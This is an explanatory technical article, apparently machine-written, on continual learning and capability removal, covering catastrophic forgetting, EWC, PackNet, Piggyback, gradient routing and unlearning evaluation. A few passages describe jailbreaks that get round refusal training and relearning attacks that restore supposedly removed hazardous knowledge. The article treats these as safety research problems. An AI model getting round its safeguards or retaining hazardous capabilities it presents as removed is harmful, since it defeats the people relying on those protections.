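# Assigning weights to tasks: PackNet, Piggyback, low-rank adapters and gradient routing in continual learning and capability removal

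## Forgetting, removal and the idea of giving each task its own weights

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, called weights, and ordinary training can change any of them. Several training methods limit which weights each task can use, or which weights each piece of training data can change. PackNet and Piggyback switch individual weights on or off for each task. Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, leave the network's original weights unchanged and train a small set of added weights. Gradient routing controls which parts of the network each training example can change.

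Researchers use these methods for continual learning and capability removal. Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks without unrestricted access to data from earlier tasks. Capability removal means producing a model that lacks the knowledge or skill for a task, rather than one that has it but does not use it when prompted.

### How training on one task undoes another

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes a deep network as a stack of layers, each a linear projection followed by a simple non-linear function, such as setting negative values to zero. The numbers that define a projection form a weight matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j sets how strongly the layer's input j counts towards its output i. In the forward pass, the network multiplies its input by the first matrix, applies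 the non-linear function, and feeds the result to the next layer, repeating this until it reaches the final output. A loss function turns the gap between that output and the correct one into a single number. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose, and backpropagation computes it by working from the loss back through the layers. Training consists of many updates, each of which subtracts from every weight its gradient times a small constant called the learning rate.

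A toy network has one weight, w, and predicts w times its input. Task A has a single example, with input 1 and correct answer 2, so its loss is (w − 2)² and its gradient is 2(w − 2). Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.25, updates move w to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2. Task B has the same input, but its correct answer is −1. If training on task B starts at w = 2, the gradient is 6, so the first update lowers w to 0.5, and later ones bring it close to −1. Task A's loss has by then risen from 0 to nearly 9, because task B's gradient doesn't take task A's loss into account. This loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on a new one is called catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give the same cause for it in large networks, where training for task B changes weights that mattered for task A.

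With one weight, the conflict is unavoidable because no value of w suits both tasks. Larger networks usually have room for both, but they still forget. A model with two inputs and two weights, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows how this happens. Task A's example is the input (1, 0) with answer 2, and task B's is the input (1, 1) with answer −1. The weights (2, −3) solve both exactly. But if training on task B starts from (2, 0), which solves task A, both weights get the same gradient because both inputs are 1. They end at (0.5, −1.5), where task A's loss is 2.25. If w₁ is held at 2 and only w₂ is trained, the weights reach (2, −3) and task A is still solved.

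### Adding without losing, deleting without damaging

Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe continual learning as incremental learning from a stream of data that changes over time. Mixing old examples in with the new ones prevents forgetting, because the updates then serve all the tasks at once. This requires access to the old examples, which Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, point out may be unrecorded, proprietary or too cumbersome to use. They give the example of a superintendent who wants to add a check for improper footwear to a system that checks building workers for safety vests. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts continual learning among the major unresolved problems of machine learning.

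Work on capability removal began instead with worries about misuse. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The main safeguard at the time was to train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can get round refusals with cleverly built prompts (jailbreaks). A model without the hazardous knowledge could not reveal it even if jailbroken. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, likewise want models to lack the internal mechanisms for a task, not merely perform badly at it. Removal must also preserve the model's other capabilities, which is difficult where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, as they do in virology.

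Giving each task its own weights can serve both goals because a network's output depends only on the weights it uses. If training on task B leaves alone every weight that task A uses, task A's outputs cannot change, and ensuring this doesn't require the old data. If a capability depends on weights that nothing else uses, deleting those weights removes it without affecting the rest. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite experiments on mice that illustrate both ideas. Learning a skill enlarges particular contact points between neurons, the enlargement persists while the animal learns other things, and erasing those contact points erases the skill.

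Keeping a task and removing one require different restrictions, though. In the two-weight network, setting w₂ to zero after training removes task B (its loss goes from 0 to 9) and leaves task A perfect. Setting w₁ to zero removes task A, but it also moves task B's prediction from −1 to −3, because task B's solution relied on w₁. Protecting a weight from change is enough to keep the task it is assigned to. Removing that task cleanly also requires that other tasks were prevented from using the weight and that the capability has no second copy elsewhere.

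### Weight masks and gradient masks

Use and change correspond to two different kinds of mask. Here is a weight matrix W, a mask M of the same shape, and the gradient G that one training example produces for W:

```
W = [ 2.0  -1.0 ]    M = [ 1  0 ]    G = [  0.4   0.4 ]
    [ 0.5   3.0 ]        [ 1  1 ]        [ -0.2  -0.2 ]
```

As a weight mask, M multiplies W entry by entry in the forward pass, which switches off the top-right weight. For the input (1, 1), the layer's outputs change from (1, 3.5) to (2, 3.5). While the mask is applied, the switched-off weight does not affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and training does not change it.

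When M is used as a gradient mask, it multiplies G instead. The forward pass doesn't change, so the outputs are still (1, 3.5) and the top-right weight still contributes its −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update changes the other three weights to 1.8, 0.6 and 3.1 and leaves the top-right weight at −1.

A gradient mask that stays the same for all data amounts to freezing some of the weights. Gradient routing instead uses masks that can differ from one training example to the next. Mask entries can also be fractions, which slow learning without stopping it. Cloud and colleagues apply their masks to the outputs of layers rather than directly to the weights. Their code splits each output into two parts that add up to the original value, and lets gradients flow back through only one of them. Blocking the gradient there also stops it from reaching earlier layers by the same path.

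### The vocabulary of removal

Work on removal uses two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which a method adjusts the original weights to remove the information in the forget set while preserving the model's behaviour on the retain set.

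Data filtering avoids the problem by leaving the forget data out of training. Cloud and colleagues treat it as the gold standard, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines successful unlearning as producing a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Filtering requires a full training run each time the list of unwanted material changes, and it misses forget data that nobody has labelled. This is why Cloud and colleagues emphasise absorption, the tendency of unlabelled forget data to be learned in the region already set aside for labelled examples.

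Ablation means zeroing or deleting a chosen part of the network after training. Post-hoc unlearning changes a trained model to suppress or remove knowledge. The usual baseline is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes the model so that its activations at a chosen layer move towards one fixed random vector when it processes text from the forget set, the data representing the knowledge to be removed. A second term in the loss keeps the activations for text from the retain set, the data representing knowledge to be kept, close to those of the original model.

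### Why a high forget loss proves little

Suppose a network stores two facts as the weights a = 2 and b = 5 and multiplies both by a shared gate g before output. With g = 1, it outputs both correctly. An unlearning method that sets g to 0 leaves a and b unchanged, although the squared errors on the two facts rise to 4 and 25, just as they would if both weights had been erased. If the network is then retrained on the first fact alone, the gradient on g is −8, and a single update at a learning rate of 0.125 returns g to 1. The network again outputs 5 for the second fact, even though the retraining data never contained it. If the method had set b to 0 instead, training on the first fact could not have restored the 5.

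Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the distinction exact. Their definition applies to questions whose answers nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the other year been the true one. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, meaning that the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y share no information.

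Nobody can compute that quantity for a language model, so researchers use relearning tests. They fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the forget data and measure how fast the capability returns. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger note that it is hard to say what counts as fast, because any model can be taught a fact from scratch. They address this by splitting the forget set into independent facts, retraining on four fifths of them (628 items) and testing on the remaining 157. Learning the date of one event doesn't help a model date another, so whatever returns on the held-out facts must already have been in the weights.

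They tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods including RMU. When unlearning lowered retain accuracy by at most 5%, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, under all three methods. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could restore performance almost completely, which is hard to explain as re-teaching. *BLUR* (2025) warns that even ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text can undo unlearning by accident.

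Some earlier evidence pointed the other way. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on models treated with CUT, a forerunner of RMU. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that CUT did more than hide the knowledge superficially. Deeb and Roger reply that probes can find only what is present in the activations, and that they also fail on RMU models that can still be jailbroken. Their objection seems right, because in the gate example a probe placed after the gate would find nothing.

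More recent measurements show that a model can retain knowledge even when its loss on the text it was meant to forget rises sharply. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, and its perplexity on forget text rose about ten-thousandfold. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so this adds roughly 9 to the loss. A fixed amount of relearning still restored 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forget questions. After three harsher methods, relearning restored at most 1.2 points, but those methods had also raised perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text a hundredfold or more. The models had collapsed, and collapsed models relearn poorly regardless of what they once knew. A method may also limit recovery by slowing fine-tuning without removing any knowledge.

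A relearning test is informative only alongside a check on general performance and, ideally, a reference model. Where researchers can do a second training run, they can use a filtered model as the reference. If the treated model regains the capability no faster than the filtered model acquires it, the test gives no evidence of leftover knowledge. This doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, since a different attack might recover it.

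### Penalties and distillation

The early remedies for forgetting left every weight open to change and tried to discourage harmful changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss of the new task:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

Here θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on task A, Fᵢ estimates how much task A's performance depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. EWC takes Fᵢ from the Fisher information, which it computes from the gradients of task A. Each weight behaves as if a spring were pulling it back to its old value.

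EWC has to penalise changes to some weights more than others. In the two-weight network, task A never uses w₂, so F₂ is zero, w₂ moves freely to −3 and the network does both tasks perfectly. If both weights instead have a penalty coefficient of 1, training settles at (1, −1) and each task ends with a loss of 1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits, where each new task shuffled the pixels in its own fixed way. Plain training made the network forget the old tasks, and equal penalties left it too little freedom to learn new ones, but EWC let it learn the new tasks and remember the old ones. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, which shares the original's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting and found that it slightly impairs learning of new tasks.

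Learning without Forgetting (LwF), Li and Hoiem's method, constrains a network's outputs, whereas EWC constrains its weights. Before training on a new task, LwF runs the new images through the old network and records the probabilities that the old task's output layer produces. It then trains the network to predict the correct labels for the new task and to reproduce the recorded probabilities for the old one. Training a network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. LwF needs no old data, but it protects the old behaviour only on images like the new ones. If a bird classifier is trained on photographs of cars, for example, the recorded probabilities contain little information about how it distinguishes birds. Li and Hoiem concede that the new images may sample the old task poorly.

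In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) call both techniques proxy losses. Each adds a term to the new task's loss that stands in for performance on the old task, and a strong enough pull from the new task can outweigh that term. In the one-weight network, a spring can only hold the weight at some point between 2 and −1. PackNet instead freezes the old task's weights, so it has to find weights for the next task in a network that has already trained all of them.

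## PackNet: pruning a network to make room for the next task

PackNet makes room for a new task by pruning, which means setting some of a trained network's weights to zero. Large networks can lose many of their weights this way and still do their task almost as well. Mallya and Lazebnik then train the zeroed weights on the next task and keep all the other weights frozen.

### Magnitude pruning

The pruning rule comes from Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, who wanted to make image classifiers small enough for mobile devices. They trained a network, removed every weight whose absolute value fell below a threshold, and retrained the remaining weights to compensate. This method, called magnitude pruning, cut VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, from 138 million weights to 10.3 million with no loss of accuracy.

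Magnitude pruning works because a layer multiplies each input by a weight, so a weight near zero usually adds little to the output. It can go wrong because a small weight on a large input may matter more than a large weight on an input that is nearly always zero. Older methods use second derivatives of the loss to estimate the damage from each removal. Han and colleagues acknowledge reports that these methods give better accuracy, but the derivatives take extra computation. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey, adds that magnitude pruning may remove a weight before removing other weights has made it important.

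Retraining recovers much of the accuracy lost to pruning. Han and colleagues could remove half the weights of AlexNet, an older image classifier, without retraining and lose no accuracy. With retraining, one round of pruning could shrink the network fivefold, and repeated rounds could shrink it ninefold.

*DSD* (2016), short for dense-sparse-dense training, prunes and retrains a network, then restores the pruned weights at zero and trains the whole network on the same task. The resulting network was often more accurate than one trained the ordinary way. PackNet also trains pruned weights again, but on a different task and with the surviving weights fixed.

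### The algorithm

VGG-16 has convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights (filters) across an image, followed by fully connected layers, which link every input to every output. PackNet treats both kinds of layer in the same way:

1. Train the network on task 1.
2. In each layer, sort the weights by absolute value and set the smallest 50% or 75% to zero.
3. Retrain the surviving weights on task 1, holding the others at zero.
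4. Freeze the survivors permanently.
5. Add an output layer for task 2 and train the zeroed weights on task 2's data. The frozen weights still take part in the forward pass.
6. Prune the weights that task 2 has just trained, retrain the ones that survive, and freeze them.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for each further task until no free weights remain.

Here is the procedure on a layer with four weights and one output, with invented values:

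```
                                    w1     w2     w3     w4
train on task 1                    2.0   -0.3    1.5    0.1
zero the smaller half              2.0    0      1.5    0
retrain, then freeze               2.1    0      1.4    0
train the free weights on task 2   2.1    0.8    1.4   -0.2
zero the smaller of the two        2.1    0.8    1.4    0
retrain, then freeze               2.1    0.7    1.4    0
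train the free weight on task 3    2.1    0.7    1.4   -0.5

task that owns the weight          1      2      1      3
```

To run task 1, the system switches off w2 and w4, which restores the layer to its exact state at the end of task 1. Task 2 uses w1, w2 and w3, and task 3 uses all four. Each task therefore uses the weights of every earlier task but updates only its own. During training on task 2, the weight mask includes the frozen weights in the forward pass, and the gradient mask prevents updates to them. The gradient mask is the same for all of task 2's data, so PackNet can be seen as a coarse form of gradient routing.

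Weights are shared only from earlier tasks to later ones. Task 1 never uses w2, but task 2 uses w1 and w3, so deleting task 1's weights would damage both tasks. PackNet also cannot switch off an earlier weight for task 2, even if that weight hurts task 2's performance.

PackNet does not mask biases or batch-normalisation values. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to each output. Batch normalisation, which many networks use to keep activations on a steady scale, has its own gain and bias, plus running averages of the mean and variance. All the tasks share these values, so changing them for task 2 would alter task 1's outputs. Mallya and Lazebnik therefore freeze them after the first round of pruning and retraining. Giving each task its own biases made almost no difference (the error on bird photographs was 25.62%, against 25.72% with shared biases). Separate batch-normalisation values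 improved the results, but Mallya and Lazebnik preferred to share them because that was simpler and needed less storage.

The extra retraining makes the whole procedure take about 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### How quickly the room runs out

Leaving out its final output layer, VGG-16 has about 134 million weights. Mallya and Lazebnik work through the case where PackNet prunes 50% after the first task and 75% after each later one:

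| Task | Weights it can train (millions) | Weights it keeps | Weights left free | Weights it reads when it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 67 | 16.75 | 50.25 | 83.75 |
| 3 | 50.25 | about 13 | about 37 | about 96 |

In general, let P be the number of weights and pₖ the fraction that PackNet prunes after task k. The number still free after task k, Fₖ, and the number that task k keeps, Uₖ, are:

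Fₖ = P · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ

Uₖ = (1 − pₖ) · Fₖ₋₁, with F₀ = P

If the pruning fraction p is the same for every added task, each task multiplies the number of free weights by p. With p = 0.75, the 67 million free weights fall to 6.7 million after eight added tasks. Pruning 90% would leave 29 million, and pruning 50% would leave about 260,000. Heavier pruning leaves more free weights for later tasks but gives each task fewer weights of its own.

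A fixed pruning fraction gives later tasks smaller and smaller shares of the weights. For N tasks to get equal shares, task k must keep 1/(N − k + 1) of the free weights, so the pruning fraction is (N − k)/(N − k + 1). With four tasks, the schedule is to prune 75%, then 67%, then 50%, and then nothing. This requires knowing the number of tasks in advance and leaves no free weights for a fifth. Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024), in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as limited plasticity, a reduced ability to learn new tasks in exchange for keeping old ones.

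The totals also overstate how much room VGG-16 has for new tasks. By Han and colleagues' count, two fully connected layers hold about 120 million of the 134 million weights. PackNet prunes every layer by the same percentage, so only about 7 million of the 67 million free weights are in convolutional layers. When Mallya and Lazebnik trained free weights in selected layers only, training those in the convolutional layers improved accuracy the most. The network could therefore have too few useful weights left for a new task even with tens of millions still free.

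### Storing the masks

Storing a separate mask for each task would take one bit per weight per task. PackNet needs less storage because each task also uses the weights assigned to earlier tasks. It can store just one number per weight, identifying the task that first used it, and the mask for task k then includes every weight numbered k or lower. For N tasks, this takes log₂(N) bits per weight, rounded up to a whole number.

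VGG-16 without its output layer takes up 537 MB at 32 bits per weight. Adding one task requires one extra bit per weight, or about 17 MB. Adding three tasks, for four in all, requires two extra bits per weight, or about 34 MB, a sixteenth of the network's size. With the output layers included, the four-task network takes up 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks.

Real implementations use more space. Mallya and Lazebnik's code stores each label in a byte, which comes to 134 MB for VGG-16 by the same arithmetic. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026), which tests 18 continual learning methods on radar signals, reports 18.5 MB of masks for a 14.8 MB network with ten tasks. Four-bit labels would have taken under 2 MB.

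Masks add no computation at inference, but the network can run only one task at a time, so classifying one photograph for four tasks takes four forward passes. Each task produces different activations in the same layers, and the non-linear functions between layers prevent the system from separating them afterwards.

### Birds, cars and flowers

Mallya and Lazebnik started with VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They then added three smaller tasks that require fine distinctions: telling apart 200 kinds of bird (the CUBS dataset), 196 models of car and 102 kinds of flower. The flower task had only 2,040 training images.

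They compared PackNet with three alternatives. "Classifier only" keeps the ImageNet network unchanged and trains a new output layer for each task. LwF, Li and Hoiem's distillation method, trains the whole network. "Individual networks" fine-tunes a separate full copy of VGG-16 for each task. The table shows top-1 error, the percentage of test images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong. The PackNet figures are averages over 18 runs, three for each of the six possible task orders.

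| Method | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 28.42 | 36.76 | 56.42 | 20.50 |
| LwF | 39.23 | 30.42 | 22.97 | 15.21 |
| PackNet, 50% first pruning | 29.33 | 25.72 | 18.08 | 10.09 |
| PackNet, 75% first pruning | 30.87 | 24.95 | 15.75 | 9.75 |
| Individual networks | 28.42 | 22.57 | 13.97 | 8.65 |

A new output layer alone left more than half the cars misclassified, so the new tasks needed changes inside the network. LwF greatly reduced that error, but its ImageNet error rose by almost 11 percentage points. PackNet did better than LwF on all four tasks.

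PackNet's loss of accuracy on ImageNet, its first task, comes from pruning, before any new task is added. Pruning half the weights raised the error by 0.91 points, and pruning three quarters raised it by 2.45, but the heavier pruning lowered the error on cars from 18.08% to 15.75%. The loss on ImageNet doesn't grow as tasks are added, so whoever runs PackNet can measure it right after the first pruning and decide whether to accept it. With LwF, the error on old tasks kept rising with each new task.

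PackNet also handled a large second task, Places365, which has 1.8 million training photographs of 365 types of scene. When Places365 was added to an ImageNet network with 75% of its weights pruned, the error on Places365 was 46.99%, compared with 46.35% for a network trained on Places365 alone. Results were mixed against joint training, in which one network learns both datasets at once, although Mallya and Lazebnik present PackNet as better. The joint network had a much higher error than PackNet on ImageNet (33.49%) and a slightly lower one on Places365 (45.98%). Another group had trained the joint network, with different settings and for many more passes over the data.

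VGG-16 is easy to prune because so many of its weights are redundant. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are newer image classifiers with about 27 million and 8.6 million weights. Pruning half of their weights raised their ImageNet errors by 0.45 and 0.04 points. On birds and cars, their errors were about 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than those of individual networks. On flowers they did better than individual networks, probably because PackNet trains fewer weights and so overfits the small dataset less.

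### How much of a network a new task needs

Later tasks have less free space, so the order of tasks matters. The error on cars was 16.00% when cars came first among the added tasks, 18.34% when they came second and 19.91% when they came third. Across the three datasets, moving a task from first to third raised its error by about 3 points on average. The averages in the table don't show this effect. In the VGG-16 model that Mallya and Lazebnik released, which learned birds, then cars, then flowers, the error on birds was 22.56%, level with an individual network, while the error on flowers was 11.07%, worse than the average. Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, reran PackNet with five added tasks and found that a task's error was 4 to 7 points higher when it came last instead of first. Mallya and Lazebnik advise adding the hardest or least related task first, which helps only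 if the tasks are known in advance.

A new task can work with very few weights of its own. In one test, Mallya and Lazebnik added a single task to a half-pruned VGG-16, then pruned 90% of the weights trained for that task. After retraining, the error rose from 15.75% to 17.84% on cars, from 24.13% to 24.72% on birds and from 8.96% to 9.48% on flowers. The task then used about 6.7 million weights of its own, or 5% of the network's weights, along with the weights kept for ImageNet. When they pruned only half of a new task's weights and retrained, the error fell slightly on all three datasets, which fits the earlier finding from dense-sparse-dense training that pruning can reduce overfitting.

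These results depend on a good starting network. Mallya and Lazebnik call it essential to train on ImageNet first, since this provides general visual features that help classify birds, cars and flowers. If the first task were flowers, with its 2,040 photographs, the frozen weights would presumably be far less useful for later tasks.

The PackNet paper also tests pruning whole filters instead of individual weights. Later tasks then add filters whose outputs the earlier tasks don't use, so the earlier activations stay the same and one forward pass can serve every task. But filter pruning freed too little space. Removing 4,000 of VGG-16's 12,416 filters, about 30%, raised the ImageNet error to 30.70%, higher than after pruning half of the individual weights. Of these filters, 3,730 were in the fully connected layers, which left few filters to train in the convolutional layers. With one added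 task, the error on birds was 35.73%, barely better than training only a new output layer, compared with 24.23% for weight pruning.

### What the guarantee assumes

With PackNet, later training cannot change the outputs of a finished task, however different the later tasks are. This guarantee holds only while every number used to compute those outputs stays fixed.

PackNet needs the task identity, meaning which task each input belongs to. In the four-weight layer above, the input (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 3.5 under task 1's mask and 4.2 under task 2's. PackNet has no procedure for choosing between the masks, so a bird photograph without a task label could go through the car mask. Rabie and colleagues therefore left PackNet out of the half of their benchmark in which the network had to work without task identity.

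Each task also needs its own output layer. If the bird and car classes shared one, training on cars could raise the car scores for a bird image above the score for the correct bird, even with every earlier layer unchanged.

The weights have to be frozen completely, and masking the gradients doesn't always achieve that. Batch normalisation updates its running averages during the forward pass, without using a gradient. Some optimisers change a weight even when its current gradient is zero, because they carry over momentum from earlier updates or shrink all weights slightly at each step. The version of PackNet that Rabie and colleagues describe deals with this by restoring the frozen weights after every update.

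Even then, PackNet preserves only the pruned version of the task. ImageNet error stays at 29.33% or 30.87%, and getting back the original 28.42% requires a copy of the unpruned network. The guarantee also doesn't cover how well the network learns new tasks.

### Later tests of PackNet

*A continual learning survey* (2019) compares methods on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet split into tasks of equal size, and reports the highest average accuracy for PackNet, at 49.13%.

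In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods on a simulated robot arm that learned ten manipulation tasks, such as hammering and closing a window, and then the same ten again. PackNet had an average success rate of 80% and no measurable forgetting. The next best method, elastic weight consolidation, reached 60%, and even training on all the tasks together reached 65%.

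PackNet was less good at building on what it had already learned. Its performance fell in the second half of the sequence, even though those tasks were repeats and it could have solved them without new weights by reusing its old solutions. Wołczyk and colleagues also tried sequences of three tasks in which the first was useful for the third and the middle one was not. PackNet learned the third task less well when the middle task was included. They suggest that having to use the middle task's weights may be enough to cause harm, which would be a separate problem from the shortage of free weights.

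PackNet did less well on the radar benchmark by Rabie and colleagues, in which a network learned ten tasks covering 54 types of radar signal, with five passes over each task's data. PackNet again had no forgetting, but its final F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed detections into one percentage, was only 58.9%. LwF lost about 11 points on earlier tasks but still finished at 67.0%. The best method, GEM, which stores old examples and uses them to block harmful updates, scored 68.7%.

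PackNet lost nothing after learning each task, so its low score must come from learning the tasks less well in the first place. Networks trained on one radar task at a time average about 78%, so the gap is far larger than the few points Mallya and Lazebnik found on photographs. One likely reason is that the radar sequence starts with one of its ten small tasks and has no counterpart to ImageNet. The number of tasks probably contributes too. *SPARS* (2026) still lists saturation, where a network runs out of free weights as tasks accumulate, as a risk of giving each task its own parameters.

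## Piggyback: one binary mask per task over frozen weights

Piggyback never changes the weights of the pretrained network. For each new task it learns a mask that switches some of them off, and the network does the task with the rest. Mallya and colleagues took the idea from two results with PackNet, which showed that a new task needs changes in every layer but doesn't need many of them. They asked whether all of those changes could be made by switching weights off.

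Four weights that feed one output, such as (0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1), have 16 possible masks, which give filters such as (0.1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.9, −0.5, 0). No mask can turn 0.9 into 0.8 or −0.9. A network with millions of weights has too many masks to try one by one, so Piggyback searches for a good mask by gradient descent.

### Learning a mask by gradient descent

A mask entry is either 0 or 1, so training cannot adjust it gradually. Piggyback therefore gives every weight a second number, a real-valued score, and trains the scores. A weight is on if its score is at or above a threshold τ:

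mⱼᵢ = 1 if sⱼᵢ ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

y = (W ⊙ m)x

Here x is the layer's input, y is its output, W holds the frozen weights, m is the mask, s holds the scores, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If δy is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, backpropagation gives this gradient for the mask:

δm = (δy xᵀ) ⊙ W

The part in brackets is the gradient the weights would receive in ordinary training. Each entry is then multiplied by the frozen weight in the same position.

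The threshold stops this gradient from reaching the scores. Lowering a score from 0.0100 to 0.0099, for example, leaves the mask entry at 1. The exact derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so exact gradients would never change the scores. Piggyback instead applies δm directly to the scores, as if the threshold were not there. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named this method the straight-through estimator and credited it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In Piggyback's code, *Autograd snippet for Binarizer* (arunmallya, 2018), the backward pass is one line that returns the incoming gradient unchanged.

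Mallya and colleagues start every score at 0.01 and set the threshold to 0.005. Suppose the four weights above receive the input (1, 1, 1, 2) and the correct output is 0.5. All four weights are on, so the output is 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. With a squared-error loss, the loss is 4 and δy is also 4. One plain gradient update with a learning rate of 0.001 does the following:

```
                           w1       w2       w3       w4
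frozen weight             0.1      0.9     -0.5      1.0
input                     1        1        1        2
starting score            0.0100   0.0100   0.0100   0.0100
gradient for mask entry   0.4      3.6     -2.0      8.0
score after the update    0.0096   0.0064   0.0120   0.0020
mask after the update     1        1        1        0
```

The fourth score has dropped below 0.005, so the mask turns off w4 and the output becomes 0.5. The backbone's w4 is still 1.0, so every other task can use it.

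A weight can also be switched back on. The gradient for a mask entry contains the frozen weight but not the mask value, so it doesn't become zero when the weight is off. If the next example had the same input and a correct output of 2.5, δy would be −4, and the fourth score would rise by 0.008 to 0.010. Under a fixed weight mask, a switched-off weight gets no gradient.

### How good the borrowed gradient is

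Bengio and colleagues describe the straight-through estimator as clearly biased. It has the right sign with a single layer of thresholds, but they found no such guarantee when a gradient passes back through several layers. They applied thresholds to neurons, whereas Piggyback applies them to weights. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), which trains weight masks in a similar way, points out that each gradient path then crosses at most one threshold. The gradient reaches an early layer through the masked weights of later layers but not through their scores, because the scores don't depend on the layer's input. The errors therefore cannot build up from layer to layer.

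Mancini, Ricci and colleagues (2018) show in *Adding New Tasks to a Single Network with Weight Transformations* that the update to a single mask entry's score has the right sign. The update lowers the score if the loss slopes upward as the entry grows, and raises the score if the loss slopes downward. The argument works for any strictly increasing function used in place of the threshold, not just the identity. They also tried the sigmoid, which resembles a threshold more closely, and saw no particular advantage.

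A correct slope still doesn't guarantee that switching a weight off will help, because the mask jumps from 1 to 0. If a single weight of 1 receives the input 1 and the correct output is 0.7, the output is too high, so training lowers the weight's score. Once the score crosses the threshold, the output falls to 0 and the squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.49. The gradient then reverses and raises the score again. Mallya and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients are noisy, and cite earlier work on binary-weight networks in which such noise helped prevent overfitting.

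### Starting values and step sizes

Because δm contains W, the scores of large weights move faster than those of small ones. In the example, w4's score moved twenty times as far as w1's. Some of that difference is useful, since removing a large weight usually changes the output more. But typical weight sizes vary from layer to layer in a pretrained network, so a learning rate that suits one layer can be too high or too low for another.

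Mallya and colleagues considered two remedies. One sets each starting score in proportion to its layer's weights, so that a given learning rate produces similar relative changes in every layer. The other starts all scores at the same value and corrects the step sizes, either by dividing each layer's gradients by its average weight size or by using Adam, an optimiser that adapts step sizes to recent gradients. Equal starting scores with Adam gave the best accuracy, by about 2 percentage points. When successive gradients are similar, Adam's steps are roughly as large as its learning rate, which was 0.0001 here. A score therefore needs about 50 updates in the same direction to fall from 0.01 to 0.005.

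The starting scores are all above the threshold, so training begins with a mask of ones, which leaves the pretrained network unchanged. Starting with random scores that switched off half the weights did not perform very well. Switching off a random half removes much of what the network gained from pretraining, and training would have to recover that before it could adapt anything. *Self-Masking Networks for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2024) also starts its scores above the threshold and lets them fall. It rescales the weights that remain on to keep their overall spread constant as others switch off.

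Mallya and colleagues also tried masks with a third value, −1, which can reverse a weight's sign. The results did not differ significantly from those with zeros and ones.

### One bit per weight

After training, Piggyback discards the scores and keeps only the mask, which takes one bit per weight. A typical weight takes 32 bits, so each added task needs storage equal to 1/32 of the network's size, or about 3%. Training needs more memory because it has to hold a full-precision score for every weight.

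With ten tasks, one of which uses the backbone unmasked, a network of n weights takes 32n bits for the weights and 9n for the masks, which is 41/32, or 1.28 times the size of one network. PackNet's labels take less space because their size grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. For ImageNet and five added tasks, PackNet needs 587 MB, Piggyback 621 MB and six separate networks 3,222 MB.

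The extra bits let Piggyback's masks overlap freely. Each mask can include or exclude any weight in the backbone, regardless of the other masks, so adding tasks doesn't use up free weights.

### Five tasks, in two orders

The main experiment adds five tasks to a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. Three are the bird, car and flower classification tasks from the PackNet experiments. The other two use images that look less like ImageNet's photographs. In WikiArt, the network identifies which of 195 artists made a painting, and in Sketch, it classifies black-and-white hand drawings of 250 kinds of object.

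Mallya and colleagues ran PackNet in two task orders, the one in the table and one with the five added tasks reversed. PackNet pruned 50% of the weights after ImageNet and 75% of the newly trained weights after each later task. The figures are top-1 error percentages, averaged over three runs.

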